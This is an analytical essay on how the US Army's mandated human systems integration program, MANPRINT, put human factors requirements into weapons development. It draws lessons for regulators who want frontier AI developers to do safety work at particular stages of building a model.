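# Mandated human systems integration and its lessons for requiring safety work in frontier AI development

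## Human factors, system development and the stages of building an AI model

Human factors engineering means designing equipment and tasks to fit what people can perceive, decide and do. Engineers did not always do this on their own, and since the 1980s armed forces and regulators have required it. These requirements usually cover a broader management process, human systems integration (HSI), which considers human factors together with staffing, skills, training, safety and health while engineers are still designing the system. The best-documented case is the US Army's Manpower and Personnel Integration program (MANPRINT), which began in the mid-1980s.

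Governments have recently begun to ask something similar of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They want developers to have a safety discipline, with its own methods and specialist staff, for finding and reducing the ways a system can cause harm. A developer can do this work while it builds a model or leave it until the model is nearly ready for the public. Can lawmakers learn how to require this work from the record of mandated human systems integration?

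### From the tank hatch to human systems integration

In its January 1981 review *Effectiveness of U.S. Forces Can Be Increased Through Improved Weapon System Design*, the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, described two faults in American weapons that illustrate the range of human factors engineering. A soldier in winter clothing could not fit through the hatch of one tank, and a handheld missile startled the person firing it, so that shots missed. A designer could have found the first fault by comparing the size of the hatch with that of a person in winter clothing, but finding the second requires someone to fire the missile or a realistic imitation of it.

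According to GAO, a designer has to consider users' strength and body dimensions, their senses and judgment, the skills they have and can learn, how much work they can handle, and what they need for comfort and safety. Users include mechanics, so a part that nobody can reach without a special tool is a human factors fault, as is a wiring diagram too complex for the person who has to read it at the roadside.

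Human systems integration (HSI) also covers questions that changing the equipment can't answer. Its component specialties are called domains, and *Human Systems Integration*, by Schwartz, Handley and colleagues, lists the seven that the US defense department uses. Manpower is the number and mix of people a system needs. Personnel is the aptitudes and experience they must bring, and training provides the other skills they need. Human factors engineering is the domain closest to the hardware. Safety and occupational health covers risks such as accidents, noise and chemicals, force protection and survivability covers enemy attack, and habitability covers living conditions such as space, light and ventilation. Other armed forces divide the domains slightly differently. Older documents also use the terms loosely. For example, the Army's definition of human factors engineering in GAO's *The Army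 Can Better Integrate Manpower, Personnel, And Training* (1985) includes training and staffing, which the seven-domain list keeps separate.

Joining the domains is a technical problem because a choice in one affects another. Defense contractors described a typical case to GAO. When the services were short of skilled people, designers added automation: built-in test equipment, and sealed modules that a soldier could swap out and send away for repair. This reduced the need for skilled mechanics in the field, but it made the electronics more complex and could increase the number of spare modules the supply system had to stock. A manpower specialist might reasonably consider the result a success, and a logistician might reasonably disagree.

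Someone then has to choose, so HSI is also a management problem. The US Department of War's current page, *Human Systems Integration*, defines HSI as both an engineering process and a program management effort. McCullough, who works on HSI for the US Marine Corps, writes in *Check Tables HSI* that manpower, personnel and training usually head the list of HSI-related cost drivers. In the early 1980s, separate Army organizations handled equipment, training and personnel policy. GAO found that each was drawing up its own plan for improvement and that nobody was responsible for one overall plan. Schwartz and colleagues assign the choice to a human systems integrator, who need not be an expert in any domain but must understand systems engineering. They warn that putting this person in a "specialty engineering" team takes away the scope and authority the job requires.

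### The phases of a weapons program

In the US system of the 1980s, a program manager was responsible for a weapon's cost, schedule and performance during development. Senior officials held a milestone review between phases to decide whether the program could proceed. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, describes the sequence. It began with Milestone 0, a decision that the military needed a new system, and then ran through four phases.

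| Phase | Main work | Review at the end | What a change involves by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept exploration | The program office compares ways to meet the need and drafts first specifications, costs and schedules | Milestone I | A different idea on paper |
| Demonstration and validation | Contractors build prototypes; the program office trades cost against performance and schedule | Milestone II | New drawings, perhaps a new prototype |
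| Full-scale development | Engineers complete the design, build test items and run tests | Milestone III | New drawings, new parts and repeated tests |
| Production and deployment | Factories build in quantity and units receive the weapon | None of the numbered milestones | Refitting weapons already in service |

The last column reflects a point that GAO took from a military standard on logistics, that changing drawings is inexpensive compared with changing hardware. GAO also cited studies showing that decisions made before Milestone I determine about 70 percent of a system's life-cycle cost, which is everything the government will spend on it from first idea to retirement. Most of the money is spent later, but by then the choice of concept has settled much of what it must buy.

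Some acquisition experts thought percentages like that one were quite high and possibly misleading, because decisions after Milestone II still strongly affect whether the services can support a weapon. GAO did find near universal agreement that early decisions offer the greatest opportunity to influence the outcome, and this weaker claim is enough to make timing important. A designer can widen a hatch on a drawing in an afternoon, but widening the hatches on a few hundred finished tanks takes far longer.

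Real programs were less tidy than the table. Of 31 major programs that Glass surveyed, 13 were highly "concurrent", meaning that production began while much of the testing still lay ahead. For example, production of the Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun started well before testing ended. The tests then raised doubts about the gun's effectiveness, especially at long range, and the Army had bought 146 of them by the time the program ended in August 1985. However, Glass's figures do not show that overlap ruins programs. Among 14 weapons developed in the 1970s, the degree of overlap explained about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth and almost none of the variation in delay. That sample is small, and overlap has advantages, especially speed. Still, test results can change a design cheaply only if they arrive before production starts.

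### The stages of a frontier AI model

AI development has no official sequence of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides it into six stages, from data collection to updates after release, and notes that the steps often overlap and repeat. Developers use their own names and boundaries for the stages. To grade disclosure, *What Carries Forward?* (2026) defines a stage as any identifiable step that substantively changes the model. This definition suits that purpose, but it excludes evaluation and internal deployment because a developer can test or use a model without changing it. Both steps matter a good deal for safety, so the sequence below includes them.

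**Planning and data.** The developer decides what to build and then collects, cleans and filters the training data. Filtering can remove duplicates, private information and examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Nearly every decision can still be changed at this stage. Curating so much data takes a lot of labor, but the developer can still add a filtering rule without having to retrain a model.

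**Pretraining.** In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model. During the run, the developer can test intermediate versions, change the remaining data or stop. Afterwards, the closest equivalent to recutting armor plate is training again without a given body of text, which is the only way to be sure that the model was not trained on it.

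After pretraining, developers shape the base model's behavior through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so changing its behavior at this stage is fairly cheap compared with another pretraining run. However, post-training still requires a lot of labor, and it has supplied a growing share of capability gains since early 2025.

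**Evaluation.** Tests check what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for running them during training as well as after it. If a finished model did badly, the paper says, a regulator could require the company to run more tests, add more safeguards around the model, or do more post-training on different data, none of which would change the base model's pretraining.

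**Internal deployment.** Companies often use a model themselves before the public sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers increasingly use such models for their own engineering and AI research. This period can be long. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview before its announcement in April 2026. Because no outside customers depend on the model yet, the company can withdraw it, retrain it or narrow its permissions with little disruption. But the model may already have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's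 code, so a flaw can do damage before any decision about release. Weapons programs offer no good parallel, because a tank being tested does not help to design the next one.

**Release.** The developer combines the model with other software, such as content filters and web browsing tools, and opens it to users. What the developer can still change depends on how it releases the model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can adjust a filter or shut off access. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numerical settings that training produced, it cannot recall them, and users can remove safeguards more easily.

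After releasing a model, developers continue to correct it with further fine-tuning or connect it to databases of recent facts, which avoids repeating all of pretraining. AI differs most from hardware at this stage, because a developer can change a hosted model for all its users at once, while the Army would have to refit its tanks one by one.

Late changes cost more in both fields, but the cost rises at different points. In AI it rises steeply with pretraining and again with the publication of weights. Between and after those points, a developer can still alter a model's behavior for a modest sum, though experiments are needed to show whether a late correction works as well as an early one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, describes developers as combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that one can catch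 what another misses.

### Four questions about a mandate

AI products may well need HSI. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found that AI development often does not follow good HSI practice. It cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. This report, however, examines the HSI mandates as a long trial of what happens when an authority orders engineers to include specialists they had been leaving out.

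A mandate, in this sense, is a binding requirement to do such work. Four questions are enough to take one apart:

- Who must do what?
- By when?
- Who checks?
- What follows if it is not done?

Glass reports that the 1987 Defense Authorization Act barred major programs from going beyond low-rate production until they had completed initial operational testing, a trial of the weapon under realistic field conditions. The program had to run the test before the decision on full-rate production. A designated defense department official had to certify the testing as acceptable, and a program that fell short could not proceed.

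The Army's personnel chief had a vaguer duty. A regulation required this officer, before each milestone review, to "assess" the manpower and personnel planning and the human factors analysis, and to "ensure" that somebody had identified the problems. The deadline was clear, but GAO found in 1985 that the personnel office had never defined what assessing and ensuring involved, leaving each staff officer to decide. Those staff officers also did not automatically receive the human factors analyses that might have given the review a reason to hold a program back.

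A mandate can do well on all four questions and still apply too late. Glass observed that few programs were cancelled once low-rate production had begun, and the 1987 rule applied only after that point. A tank with a bad hatch could already be in production by the time it reached the test.

Weapons programs had milestones that could serve as deadlines, because the government was the customer and its officials decided whether the next phase would go ahead. Frontier AI developers mostly make that decision themselves. Even the obvious deadline, "before deployment", needs careful definition, because *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that "deploy" can usually be read to cover more than public or commercial release. A lawmaker who uses the word in a statute has to decide whether the deadline falls when the public gets the model or when the company's own engineers do.

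## Why human requirements reached designers too late

The American armed services had human factors standards, laboratories and specialists before MANPRINT existed, but the specialists' knowledge often failed to reach designers or reached them after the design was settled. GAO tried to find out why in a 1981 review. Its auditors visited units in the United States and Europe and chose weapons with faults that mattered to the mission, affected more than one copy of the equipment and looked preventable. They then traced each fault through the program's history to the decision behind it. They could explain most of the faults, and every explanation seemed to involve too little attention, during design, to how a unit would operate, repair and supply the weapon.

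The auditors picked weapons because they had problems, so this method helps explain how things go wrong but is poor for estimating how often they do. The auditors had no trouble-free weapons for comparison, and some of the programs that produced such weapons may have neglected their users just as badly. GAO acknowledged that it was difficult to pinpoint how much effectiveness the services had lost.

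In its review, GAO reported indications that human error may cause over 50 percent of all weapon system failures. The services' failure reports could not confirm this, because they usually attributed failures to hardware unless a person was clearly the cause. GAO relied instead on interviews and on estimates by the defense department and a contractor. Both estimates put the share at 50 percent or more for major systems.

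Even if that figure is right, it counts human errors, and only some human errors are design faults. Many of the deficiencies that appeared when the P-3 and S-3 aircraft were first deployed were operator errors induced by poorly designed displays and controls. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such errors "forced errors", a term from tennis. A mechanic who skips a step in a clear manual also makes a human error, but not one caused by design. In *Organizational Context of Human Factors*, Perrow (1982) also argued that after a failure, investigators tend to blame the operator whenever they can't find a broken part, which is the opposite of the bias GAO found. Both biases may be real, since routine breakdowns and publicized accidents are investigated differently. With possible biases in both directions, the 50 percent estimate is a good reason to look harder at design, but little more.

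### Numbers for the weapon, few for the soldier

Targets for speed, range, firepower, budget and delivery date were all numerical, so a program manager could see at any time whether the program was meeting them. According to GAO, pressure to meet performance goals on a tight schedule and budget led managers to trade away whatever was less visible. People told GAO's auditors that human factors and logistics had been "locked out" of design for years.

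The Army's M60A2 tank is a fair example of the result. It could fire either a shell or a missile through the same tube, which looks good in a specification, but one unit commander called its turret "fantastically complex". An organization in Europe printed a detailed checklist of the steps the crew had to follow, in order, before driving and firing.

Designers did have numbers for some human limits. Testers always considered body size, but they commonly overlooked perception, workload and performance under stress or fatigue. Most of the military specifications, standards and handbooks that GAO reviewed dealt exclusively with physical characteristics and the immediate fit between person and machine. They left out skill, proficiency, how many qualified people the service would have and how quickly those people would move to other jobs. A designer could use them to size a hatch, but not to work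 out which of two radar designs needed the scarcer kind of technician. The defense department had no specific department-wide guidance on manpower planning for new systems until August 1978.

A conscientious designer who tried to find this out anyway would have had to predict what soldiers would be like when the weapon arrived, perhaps five to ten years later. The services had no commonly accepted method or source of data for doing that. The Navy had begun its Hardman program in 1977 to work out the manpower that new systems would need, but this was only a start. Recruits were also changing quickly. *A Review of Major Issues Relating to Human-Machine Integration* (Price, Sawyer and Kidd, 1983) cites figures in which the Army's percentage of high school graduates fell from 78 to 54 between 1978 and 1980. A design based on the recruits of 1978 would have been out of date two years later, before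 anyone had built a prototype.

The defense department agreed in principle that it needed common forecasting methods, but it noted that the skill of future soldiers depends partly on their training, which depends on the system that the designers are still defining. So the personnel office can't simply give the engineers a forecast to design to. The two groups have to consult repeatedly, and a program has time for that only at the beginning.

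Specialists who lacked numbers also had trouble persuading engineers who had them. Perrow tells a story he heard at Boeing about a cockpit radio receiver for the 767 airliner. Its nearly final version had knobs that were very hard to turn. When a human factors engineer said so, the designers dismissed this as opinion. The engineer then showed by testing that only the strongest half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn the knob, but the designers rejected that too. They gave in only after the engineer spent considerable time measuring the force needed to turn the knobs on three earlier Boeing aircraft and formally presented the comparison. By then Boeing had already ordered the equipment, and someone informally estimated that the problem cost about half a million dollars.

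Human factors staff were involved early in the design of the 767's flight deck, and Perrow calls their early contribution exemplary, but the final design still included the knob. Early involvement lets specialists object while a change is cheap, but someone has to accept the objection.

### Tests that had to stay out of the way

A trial with ordinary soldiers might have caught what the standards missed. But the services' test organizations told GAO that in many cases they could run dedicated human reliability tests only on a "not-to-interfere" basis, meaning that the tests had to fit around hardware testing. Hardware testing was short of time because many programs had compressed their schedules, and too little time was often left to check whether a unit could support the weapon.

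Another problem was that the participants in early tests were usually the contractor's own technicians and engineers, who were often more skilled and experienced than the soldiers who would eventually use the system. For example, a contractor's technician might trace an electrical fault in twenty minutes with a confusing diagram. The diagram would pass the test, and nobody would learn that a soldier a few months out of training would take all afternoon. Repeating the test with more technicians doesn't help, because it biases the results in the same direction.

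When testers considered people at all, they mostly watched the operators. They paid little attention to mechanics, and when they did look at maintenance, they seemed more concerned with structuring training courses than with whether a part was hard to reach. A repair that took too long therefore led to a longer course, and the part stayed where it was. GAO believed the services had put considerable effort into adapting people to the hardware when they should have used human limits as design criteria.

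Later that year, GAO's *Guidelines for Assessing Whether Human Factors Were Considered* (1981) gave auditors a list of questions to answer about any weapons program, including whether the contractor was bound by any manpower, training or human factors constraints, and whether test results about users' proficiency had reached decision-makers in time to affect decisions. The questions suggest where experienced auditors expected to find gaps, though they are not findings.

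When GAO recommended more human factors testing, the defense department replied that the word "testing" might imply more emphasis after the fact, and that it would prefer attention to human factors at every stage of development. The reservation was reasonable, because even a well-run trial with the right soldiers finds a fault only after someone has designed it in.

### The manager who paid and the unit that saved

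Even if a specialist found a fault early and proposed a good remedy, the program manager still had to pay for it. GAO wrote in its discussion of logistics that managers and contractors had little motivation to raise development or production costs by a known amount to save an unknown amount on support later. It made a similar point about quality assurance, where the savings went to support budgets, not the acquisition budget. Human factors work has the same incentive problem, as an invented example shows.

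A program manager is developing an armored radar vehicle, and the Army plans to buy 500. Mechanics will have to change a filter on each vehicle 20 times a year, and in the current design the filter sits behind other equipment. A human factors engineer proposes moving it, which would save five hours of mechanics' time per change.

- The redesign and repeated tests cost $6 million, and each vehicle costs $4,000 more to build, which adds $2 million for 500 vehicles. The total is $8 million.
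- Each vehicle saves 100 hours of work a year. At $40 an hour that is $4,000 per vehicle, or $2 million a year for all 500. Over 20 years of service the total is $40 million.

| Whose money | Cost of the change | Saving over 20 years | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program manager's | $8 million | Nothing | Loses $8 million |
| The operating units' | Nothing | $40 million | Gains $40 million |
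| The Army's as a whole | $8 million | $40 million | Gains $32 million |

The Army should move the filter, because the later savings would exceed the cost even after discounting at any ordinary rate. But the manager answers for this year's cost, this year's schedule and the performance of the radar. The change would cost the program $8 million and save $40 million in somebody else's budget. To approve it, the manager would have to value a dollar saved there at 20 cents or more of the program's own money. If the manager thinks there is only an even chance that the savings will appear, the figure rises to 40 cents. That doubt would be reasonable, because hours saved become money saved only if the Army ends up employing fewer mechanics. The program would also have to find the $8 million, perhaps by reducing the radar's range, which reviewers will certainly ask about at the next milestone.

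Short tenures made the manager's position worse. Members of an advisory panel of industry executives and academics told GAO that a program got a new manager every three or four years, and that managers cared most about what happened on their own "watch". The first mechanic to benefit from a better filter would probably do so after the manager who approved it had left. One of the panel's suggestions was to appoint a civilian manager who would stay until the weapon was in service. The panel also said contractors already knew how to design more supportable systems and would do so if the government gave them the responsibility and a financial incentive.

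Price and colleagues reviewed 72 government reports and journal articles on the military's failures to fit machines to people. Programs often saw human factors requirements as a costly imposition and waived or delayed them. Contractors then left the work out of their bids, so the finished system did not reflect it. These shortcuts rarely affected anyone's career. The sample was not random and favored documents that addressed the problem directly, so it shows what critics were saying but not how common the practice was. Even so, Price and colleagues argue persuasively that programs will continue to waive human factors directives if speed and low initial cost are the overriding values, because "it is logical to do so."

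Perrow reached much the same view from the theory of organizations. He argued that operators bear the consequences of a poor design, while engineers may never hear of them and top management hears little, perhaps after it has awarded the next contract. Engineers prefer a compact design with standard gauges, whereas the person running the equipment wants controls that are easy to reach and hard to confuse. Perrow blamed a lack of human factors involvement for about seven explosions a year in a new steam propulsion system for Navy ships. But he said most of his account of how organizations influence designers was conjecture, and he knew of no systematic evidence or even good case studies.

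The exceptions give some indirect support to the idea that designers attend to users who can make trouble for them. According to Price and colleagues, human factors problems were within reasonable bounds in military aircraft, while Navy surface ships and a variety of Army systems were full of them. Perrow noticed that airline pilots and astronauts had high status and a significant say in design, and that an aircraft manufacturer suffers when a poorly designed door leads to a crash. But Price and colleagues pointed to other explanations: old traditions on ships, a habit of relying on plentiful sailors, and the large number of Army systems that had to work together.

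The manager lacked a believable estimate of the savings, and later researchers have found it hard to supply one. In *Human Systems Engineering and Program Success*, Algarín (2016) counted HSI-related words in 546 documents from 16 major weapons programs, then tested whether a higher percentage of these words was associated with fewer overruns, delays and performance failures. A higher share of words about manpower, personnel and training was associated with fewer schedule failures and less cost growth on some measures, but with more overspending on another. These results would not have persuaded a skeptical program manager, because they were mixed and the word list included terms such as "performance" and "management", which appear in program documents for many reasons.

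### More than fifty studies

The Army already knew about these problems by the mid-1980s. In August 1980, George Blanchard and Walter Kerwin had completed *Man/Machine Interface: A Growing Crisis*, a study for the Army Chief of Staff. According to GAO's later summary, they found that nobody was in charge of integrating manpower, personnel and training into new weapons. The Army was not adequately identifying these needs early in development, and its techniques for estimating them needed improvement. It was also not translating them into design requirements for contractors, who had no incentive to do this work well. Weapons developers needed better training in the subject. Blanchard and Kerwin gave the Army some credit for trying, but called its efforts "fragmented, based on reactions rather than vision".

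Over about four years, the Army prepared or sponsored more than 50 studies of these problems and how to solve them. When GAO's auditors arrived in 1984, many of the problems from 1980 remained. The personnel office and the materiel command were among the organizations then drawing up their own improvement plans. Each had started by reviewing the previous studies, listing the problems and checking that they still existed.

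Army studies from 1984 show some of the consequences. The Army underestimated how many maintenance personnel the Black Hawk helicopter would need, and had to begin new recruiting efforts after the helicopter was in service. The flight simulator's managers did not account for changes in the helicopter's design. When a third of the Black Hawks had come off the production line, pilots had one simulator to train on.

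The M-1 tank reached units before the Army had developed its maintenance training programs, so the Army was going to introduce the programs without formally evaluating whether they worked. Price and colleagues report that crews still considered the tank a vastly superior weapon and did not mind that it needed a few more people to maintain it. A program could therefore do very well on the qualities everyone measured and still give its mechanics training that had not been formally evaluated.

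Nobody analyzed the skills that launcher and loader crews would need for the Multiple Launch Rocket System, so the Army didn't know what skill level to require or what would happen if it had to accept a lower one. This problem was less visible than a shortage of mechanics, and arguably worse, because the Army couldn't tell whether it had a shortage.

In these three cases the Army largely adjusted its people to fit the weapon, by recruiting, retraining or hoping that crews would cope. That was often the only option left by the time the problem appeared. It also kept the cost out of the program's accounts, where the next manager might have learned from it. GAO recommended giving the personnel chief the authority to carry out a single Army-wide plan, and the Army responded with MANPRINT.

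### How much do early decisions settle?

Advocates of earlier human factors work had one powerful statistic, that decisions made before Milestone I supposedly determine 70 percent of life-cycle cost. GAO illustrated it in 1985 with a chart of decisions against time. Its 1981 review had included a chart with the same title, which GAO credited to the proceedings of an October 1977 industry symposium on Navy acquisition. The proceedings are a respectable source for what practitioners believed, but GAO did not explain how anyone had calculated the percentages. The acquisition experts who doubted the percentages were objecting to the 1981 chart.

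GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003) cites Navy analyses in which roughly 85 percent of a ship's total ownership cost is "locked in" by the second milestone, when the Navy has spent less than 10 percent. Most of the spending comes later. Research takes a small fraction of the total, procurement about 30 percent, and operation and support about 65 percent. Personnel make up about half of operation and support costs, or roughly a third of the total. A design that needs a large crew therefore commits the Navy to paying that crew for decades.

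However, the 85 percent covers decisions about design, production quantity and schedule. If the Navy buys 30 ships instead of 20, it commits much more money, and human factors engineers have no influence over that choice. The figure is therefore much larger than what starting HSI early could save.

A "committed" cost can also still change, because the service will have to pay it only if nobody revisits the decision. Services do revisit decisions. The cancellation of the DIVAD gun, for example, ended the production and most of the support that its early plans had implied. Faults in fielded weapons can be corrected too. When GAO listed unreliable batteries as a problem in the TOW antitank missile system, the defense department replied that the Army had eliminated the problem within the past 18 months by buying a new type of battery and using power from the vehicle. Good early decisions are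 also open to change. On a destroyer program that had set an ambitious early goal for a small crew, GAO found pressure to relax the goal as the design progressed.

Measuring the value of an early start requires comparing the cost of making the same change at different times, which a chart of commitments doesn't show. Many software engineers believe that an issue takes more effort to resolve the longer it stays in a system. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested this belief on 171 software projects from around the world, carried out between 2006 and 2014. As far as they knew, it was the largest study of the effect yet published. They found that resolving an issue in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than resolving it soon after it was introduced.

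Menzies and colleagues conclude that the effect of delay varies across projects, not that delay is always harmless. They also conclude that a new process meant to catch issues sooner is not guaranteed to help. Their result concerns software, so it is hard to apply to a tank hull, where a late change can require new tooling and refitting vehicles. It also covers only the effort of resolving an issue, not the harm done in the meantime. A programmer might correct a misleading cockpit display in an afternoon, but a pilot may already have misread it.

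The case for an early deadline is therefore stronger for decisions such as crew size or engine position, because so much of the later design depends on them. For a screen layout, the main reason for an early deadline is the danger of leaving a fault in place.

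## How MANPRINT put human requirements into Army programs

MANPRINT consisted mostly of documents with due dates. The Army wanted contractors to learn facts about soldiers, such as how well an ordinary mechanic reads a wiring diagram, while they could still change their designs. It therefore told particular offices to record these facts, turn them into requirements, check designs against those requirements, and report to the people who decided whether a program could continue.

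### Two generals and an audit

General Richard H. Thompson coined the term MANPRINT in 1984, according to *An Annotated Bibliography of MANPRINT-Related Assessments and Evaluations*. Thompson commanded the Army Materiel Command, which develops and buys equipment. His staff was working on one of the competing improvement plans that GAO found that year. The staff listed 150 tasks and briefed the personnel chief and other senior officers to win their cooperation. In October the command sent letters asking 31 Army organizations how they would carry out their share. The answers were due on November 20 but were only starting to arrive in December.

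General Maxwell Thurman was better placed to insist because he had been the Army's personnel chief (Deputy Chief of Staff for Personnel) and was Vice Chief of Staff from 1983 to 1987. The Army Heritage Center Foundation (2025) credits him with pushing MANPRINT into weapons development. He did so while bringing into service the M1 tank and the Black Hawk helicopter, two of the systems whose training and staffing problems the Army was then documenting. In June 1984 Thurman ordered the personnel office to review the whole subject. He wanted results so quickly that the office added the work to an existing consulting contract.

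The Army had therefore started before GAO published its audit in September 1985. The audit probably mattered most because it backed the personnel chief's office over its rivals. The defense department told GAO in August 1985 that the Army had authorized the personnel chief to publish rules for every agency involved and had created a senior executive post to lead the program. The staff officers who prepared the personnel chief for milestone reviews would get training and a standard format for raising issues, and they now reported directly to the general who represented the personnel chief at those reviews.

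The rules became Army Regulation 602-2. Booher (1987), in *Human Performance in a Technical Society*, cites a version dated July 1986. Harold Booher directed MANPRINT from 1986 to 1995. Thurman set up the MANPRINT directorate in 1986, according to the U.S. Army (2014), though the bibliography gives 1987 as the year it became official.

### From a description of soldiers to a test

MANPRINT began with six domains: manpower, personnel, training, human factors engineering, system safety and health hazards. By 2000 the Army had added soldier survivability, which includes how easily the enemy can detect a vehicle and how likely friendly troops are to fire on it by mistake.

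Two Army documents describe how the early program was supposed to work. *System MANPRINT Management Plan (SMMP)* (Rozmeski and Hinton, 1986) gives instructions for writing the central plan. *Human Factors Engineering Program* (U.S. Army, 1991), a companion to Regulation 602-2, assigns many of the other duties.

| Step | Who produced it | When | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target audience description | Training and Doctrine Command | Early, while the Army was comparing concepts | Designers and contractors |
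| Management plan | A joint working group at the Army school responsible for the equipment | Ideally before the program formally began, with later updates | Every office working on the program |
| Requirements document, then request for proposals | Training and Doctrine Command, then the program manager | Before each contract | Bidders |
| Human factors assessment | Specialists, chiefly at the Human Engineering Laboratory | Starting six months before each major milestone | The personnel chief's staff and the milestone reviewers |
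| Personnel chief's position | The personnel chief's staff officers | Before each milestone review | The review council |

The hypothetical armored radar vehicle with the badly placed filter shows how these steps connect. Suppose the Army wants its existing radar mechanics to be able to repair the vehicle with at most two weeks of extra training.

The Army first had to specify who those mechanics were, so its Training and Doctrine Command, which trains soldiers and represents them as users of equipment, wrote a target audience description. For each job, planners could look up limits on aptitude, education, physical demands and color vision. In their sample plan for a new howitzer, Rozmeski and Hinton allowed one week for writing the description.

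This gave designers some of the numbers they had lacked, but it did not solve the problem of forecasting future recruits. The sample plan assumed that the quality of the soldiers would not change, a bold assumption given how quickly recruits had changed a few years earlier. Aptitude scores are also hard to design to, because an engineer can't tell from a score how long a mechanic will take to trace a fault. In 1991 the U.S. Army still listed as a goal a database for translating descriptions of soldiers into performance figures for designers.

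The working group then put its goals for the mechanics into the System MANPRINT Management Plan. The plan set goals for each domain, scheduled the analyses to check them and listed the questions still open. It ended with an audit trail of decisions, so that new staff could see what their predecessors had done and why.

The wording of the sample howitzer plan ranged from testable to vague. One goal was for at least 90 percent of the target soldiers to perform every critical task with 95 percent reliability, which a tester could check. The plan also assumed that "skill creep", a gradual rise in the skills a job demands, would be "kept to a minimum", which a contractor could claim about almost any design. For the radar vehicle, a checkable goal might be that at least 90 percent of the mechanics can find and replace a failed module within 45 minutes, using the issued manual and standard tools.

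A school faced few consequences for writing a weak plan. The school approved the plan itself, and the personnel chief's office received a copy for information and comments. The working group could stop maintaining a plan if it recorded a reason, which was sensible for a new 9mm cartridge, the example Rozmeski and Hinton give.

A program could also drop an analysis if it ran out of money. The sample budgeted $250,000 and 9 to 12 months for a manpower analysis using Hardman, which the Army had adapted from the Navy. A study of lessons from the old howitzer would cost $30,000 and take half a year of one person's work. The program could then do only the cheaper study and write down why it had skipped the other.

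The sample schedule placed the Hardman analysis in 1989, before full-scale development, but did not compare the howitzer's needs for people and training with the plan's goals until 1993. Full-scale development would then be in its third year of four, so the Army might not learn that the crew was too small until late in the process.

A goal in the management plan did not bind a contractor. Someone had to copy it into the requirements document and then into the request for proposals (RFP), which invites companies to bid. The 1991 regulation required the Training and Doctrine Command to specify the largest training burden the Army would tolerate and minimum standards of soldier performance for critical tasks, including maintenance. Program managers had to include human performance requirements in the RFP.

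*MANPRINT In The Source Selection Process* (Automation Research Systems, 1987) explained that "shall" creates a contractual requirement, while "will" and "should" only express intentions. Officials could also judge bids only by the criteria stated in the RFP. "Mechanics from the target audience shall replace a failed module within 45 minutes" would therefore bind the radar contractor and prevent it from using its own expert technicians to show that it had met the requirement. "The vehicle should be easy to maintain" would not bind a contractor or rule out a demonstration by experts.

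By 1999 the Army had a procedure for finding requirements that were in the requirements document but missing from the RFP. Brandenburg (2000), in *MANPRINT in Acquisition*, a handbook for the staff who ran the program day to day, describes a table called a crosswalk that listed each requirement beside the matching words in the RFP, with the reason for any difference and the effect on testing. If the two did not match, the Army expected the office buying the system to correct the RFP. The crosswalk could not reveal a requirement missing from the requirements document itself, and Brandenburg told readers to assume that the Army would never meet such a requirement.

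Specialists then checked the design before each milestone. The 1991 regulation required a human factors assessment for every acquisition, made program managers arrange and fund it, and allowed no waivers. By 2000, separate organizations assessed major systems for health hazards, safety, survivability, and manpower, personnel and training, and the Army Research Laboratory drafted an overall MANPRINT assessment. The Army produced at least 583 MANPRINT assessments and evaluations, but that total doesn't measure how many designs they changed.

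Six months was long enough to write an assessment, but acting on it often took longer. Suppose the assessors watch mechanics work on the radar prototype and find that most take over an hour, partly because the wiring diagram is confusing and partly because the module sits behind a power unit. The contractor might redraw the diagram before the review but probably wouldn't move the module by then, so the program manager would come to the review promising to have it moved later.

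At the review, the personnel chief or a representative sat on the Army Systems Acquisition Review Council, which recommended to the Secretary of the Army whether the program should continue. The personnel chief could therefore influence the recommendation but could not veto the program. According to Brandenburg, the personnel staff took their concerns to the program manager first. If the manager had not resolved an issue and did not plan to, the staff could raise it in a memorandum within the program summary, the only document the council used in its review. The program manager was responsible for the rest of the summary.

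Even an issue that the Army classed as "major" did not have to stop a program. Army guidance called for resolving it as soon as possible in the next phase. A credible plan to move the module would probably be enough for the radar vehicle to move into that phase.

The operational test would show whether the plan had worked. If 20 ordinary mechanics attempted the repair and only 13 finished within 45 minutes, the contractor could not plausibly blame bad luck, because a vehicle that met the 90 percent requirement would produce 13 or fewer successes only about 0.2 percent of the time. Sixteen successes would be harder to interpret, because such a vehicle would produce 16 or fewer about 13 percent of the time.

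The 1991 regulation required the Army's test agency to determine how human performance had contributed when a system missed a critical criterion, and to identify problems that a design change could correct. But the testers needed a criterion to test against. Brandenburg expected that a requirement left out of the requirements document would probably be missing from the RFP and the test too. So if a working group forgot the mechanics when it set the requirements, the vehicle could still pass every later check.

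### What a program manager could skip

In 1986 the Army wanted a management plan started for every system, and in 1991 its specialists had to help update the plan in each phase of development. By April 2000 the plan was only "highly desirable". Brandenburg links this looser approach to acquisition reform, which had given program managers more freedom to decide what their programs needed. They could start a MANPRINT activity whenever they thought it necessary, or choose not to start one at all.

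Other steps had also become less strict. Brandenburg wrote that specialists prepared assessments "when needed or requested", whereas the 1991 rule had allowed no waivers, though the personnel chief would still want an independent assessment before each milestone. Program offices normally could not make military standards compulsory in an RFP, so specialists could usually offer them only as guidelines. Regulation 602-2 was being redrafted at the time.

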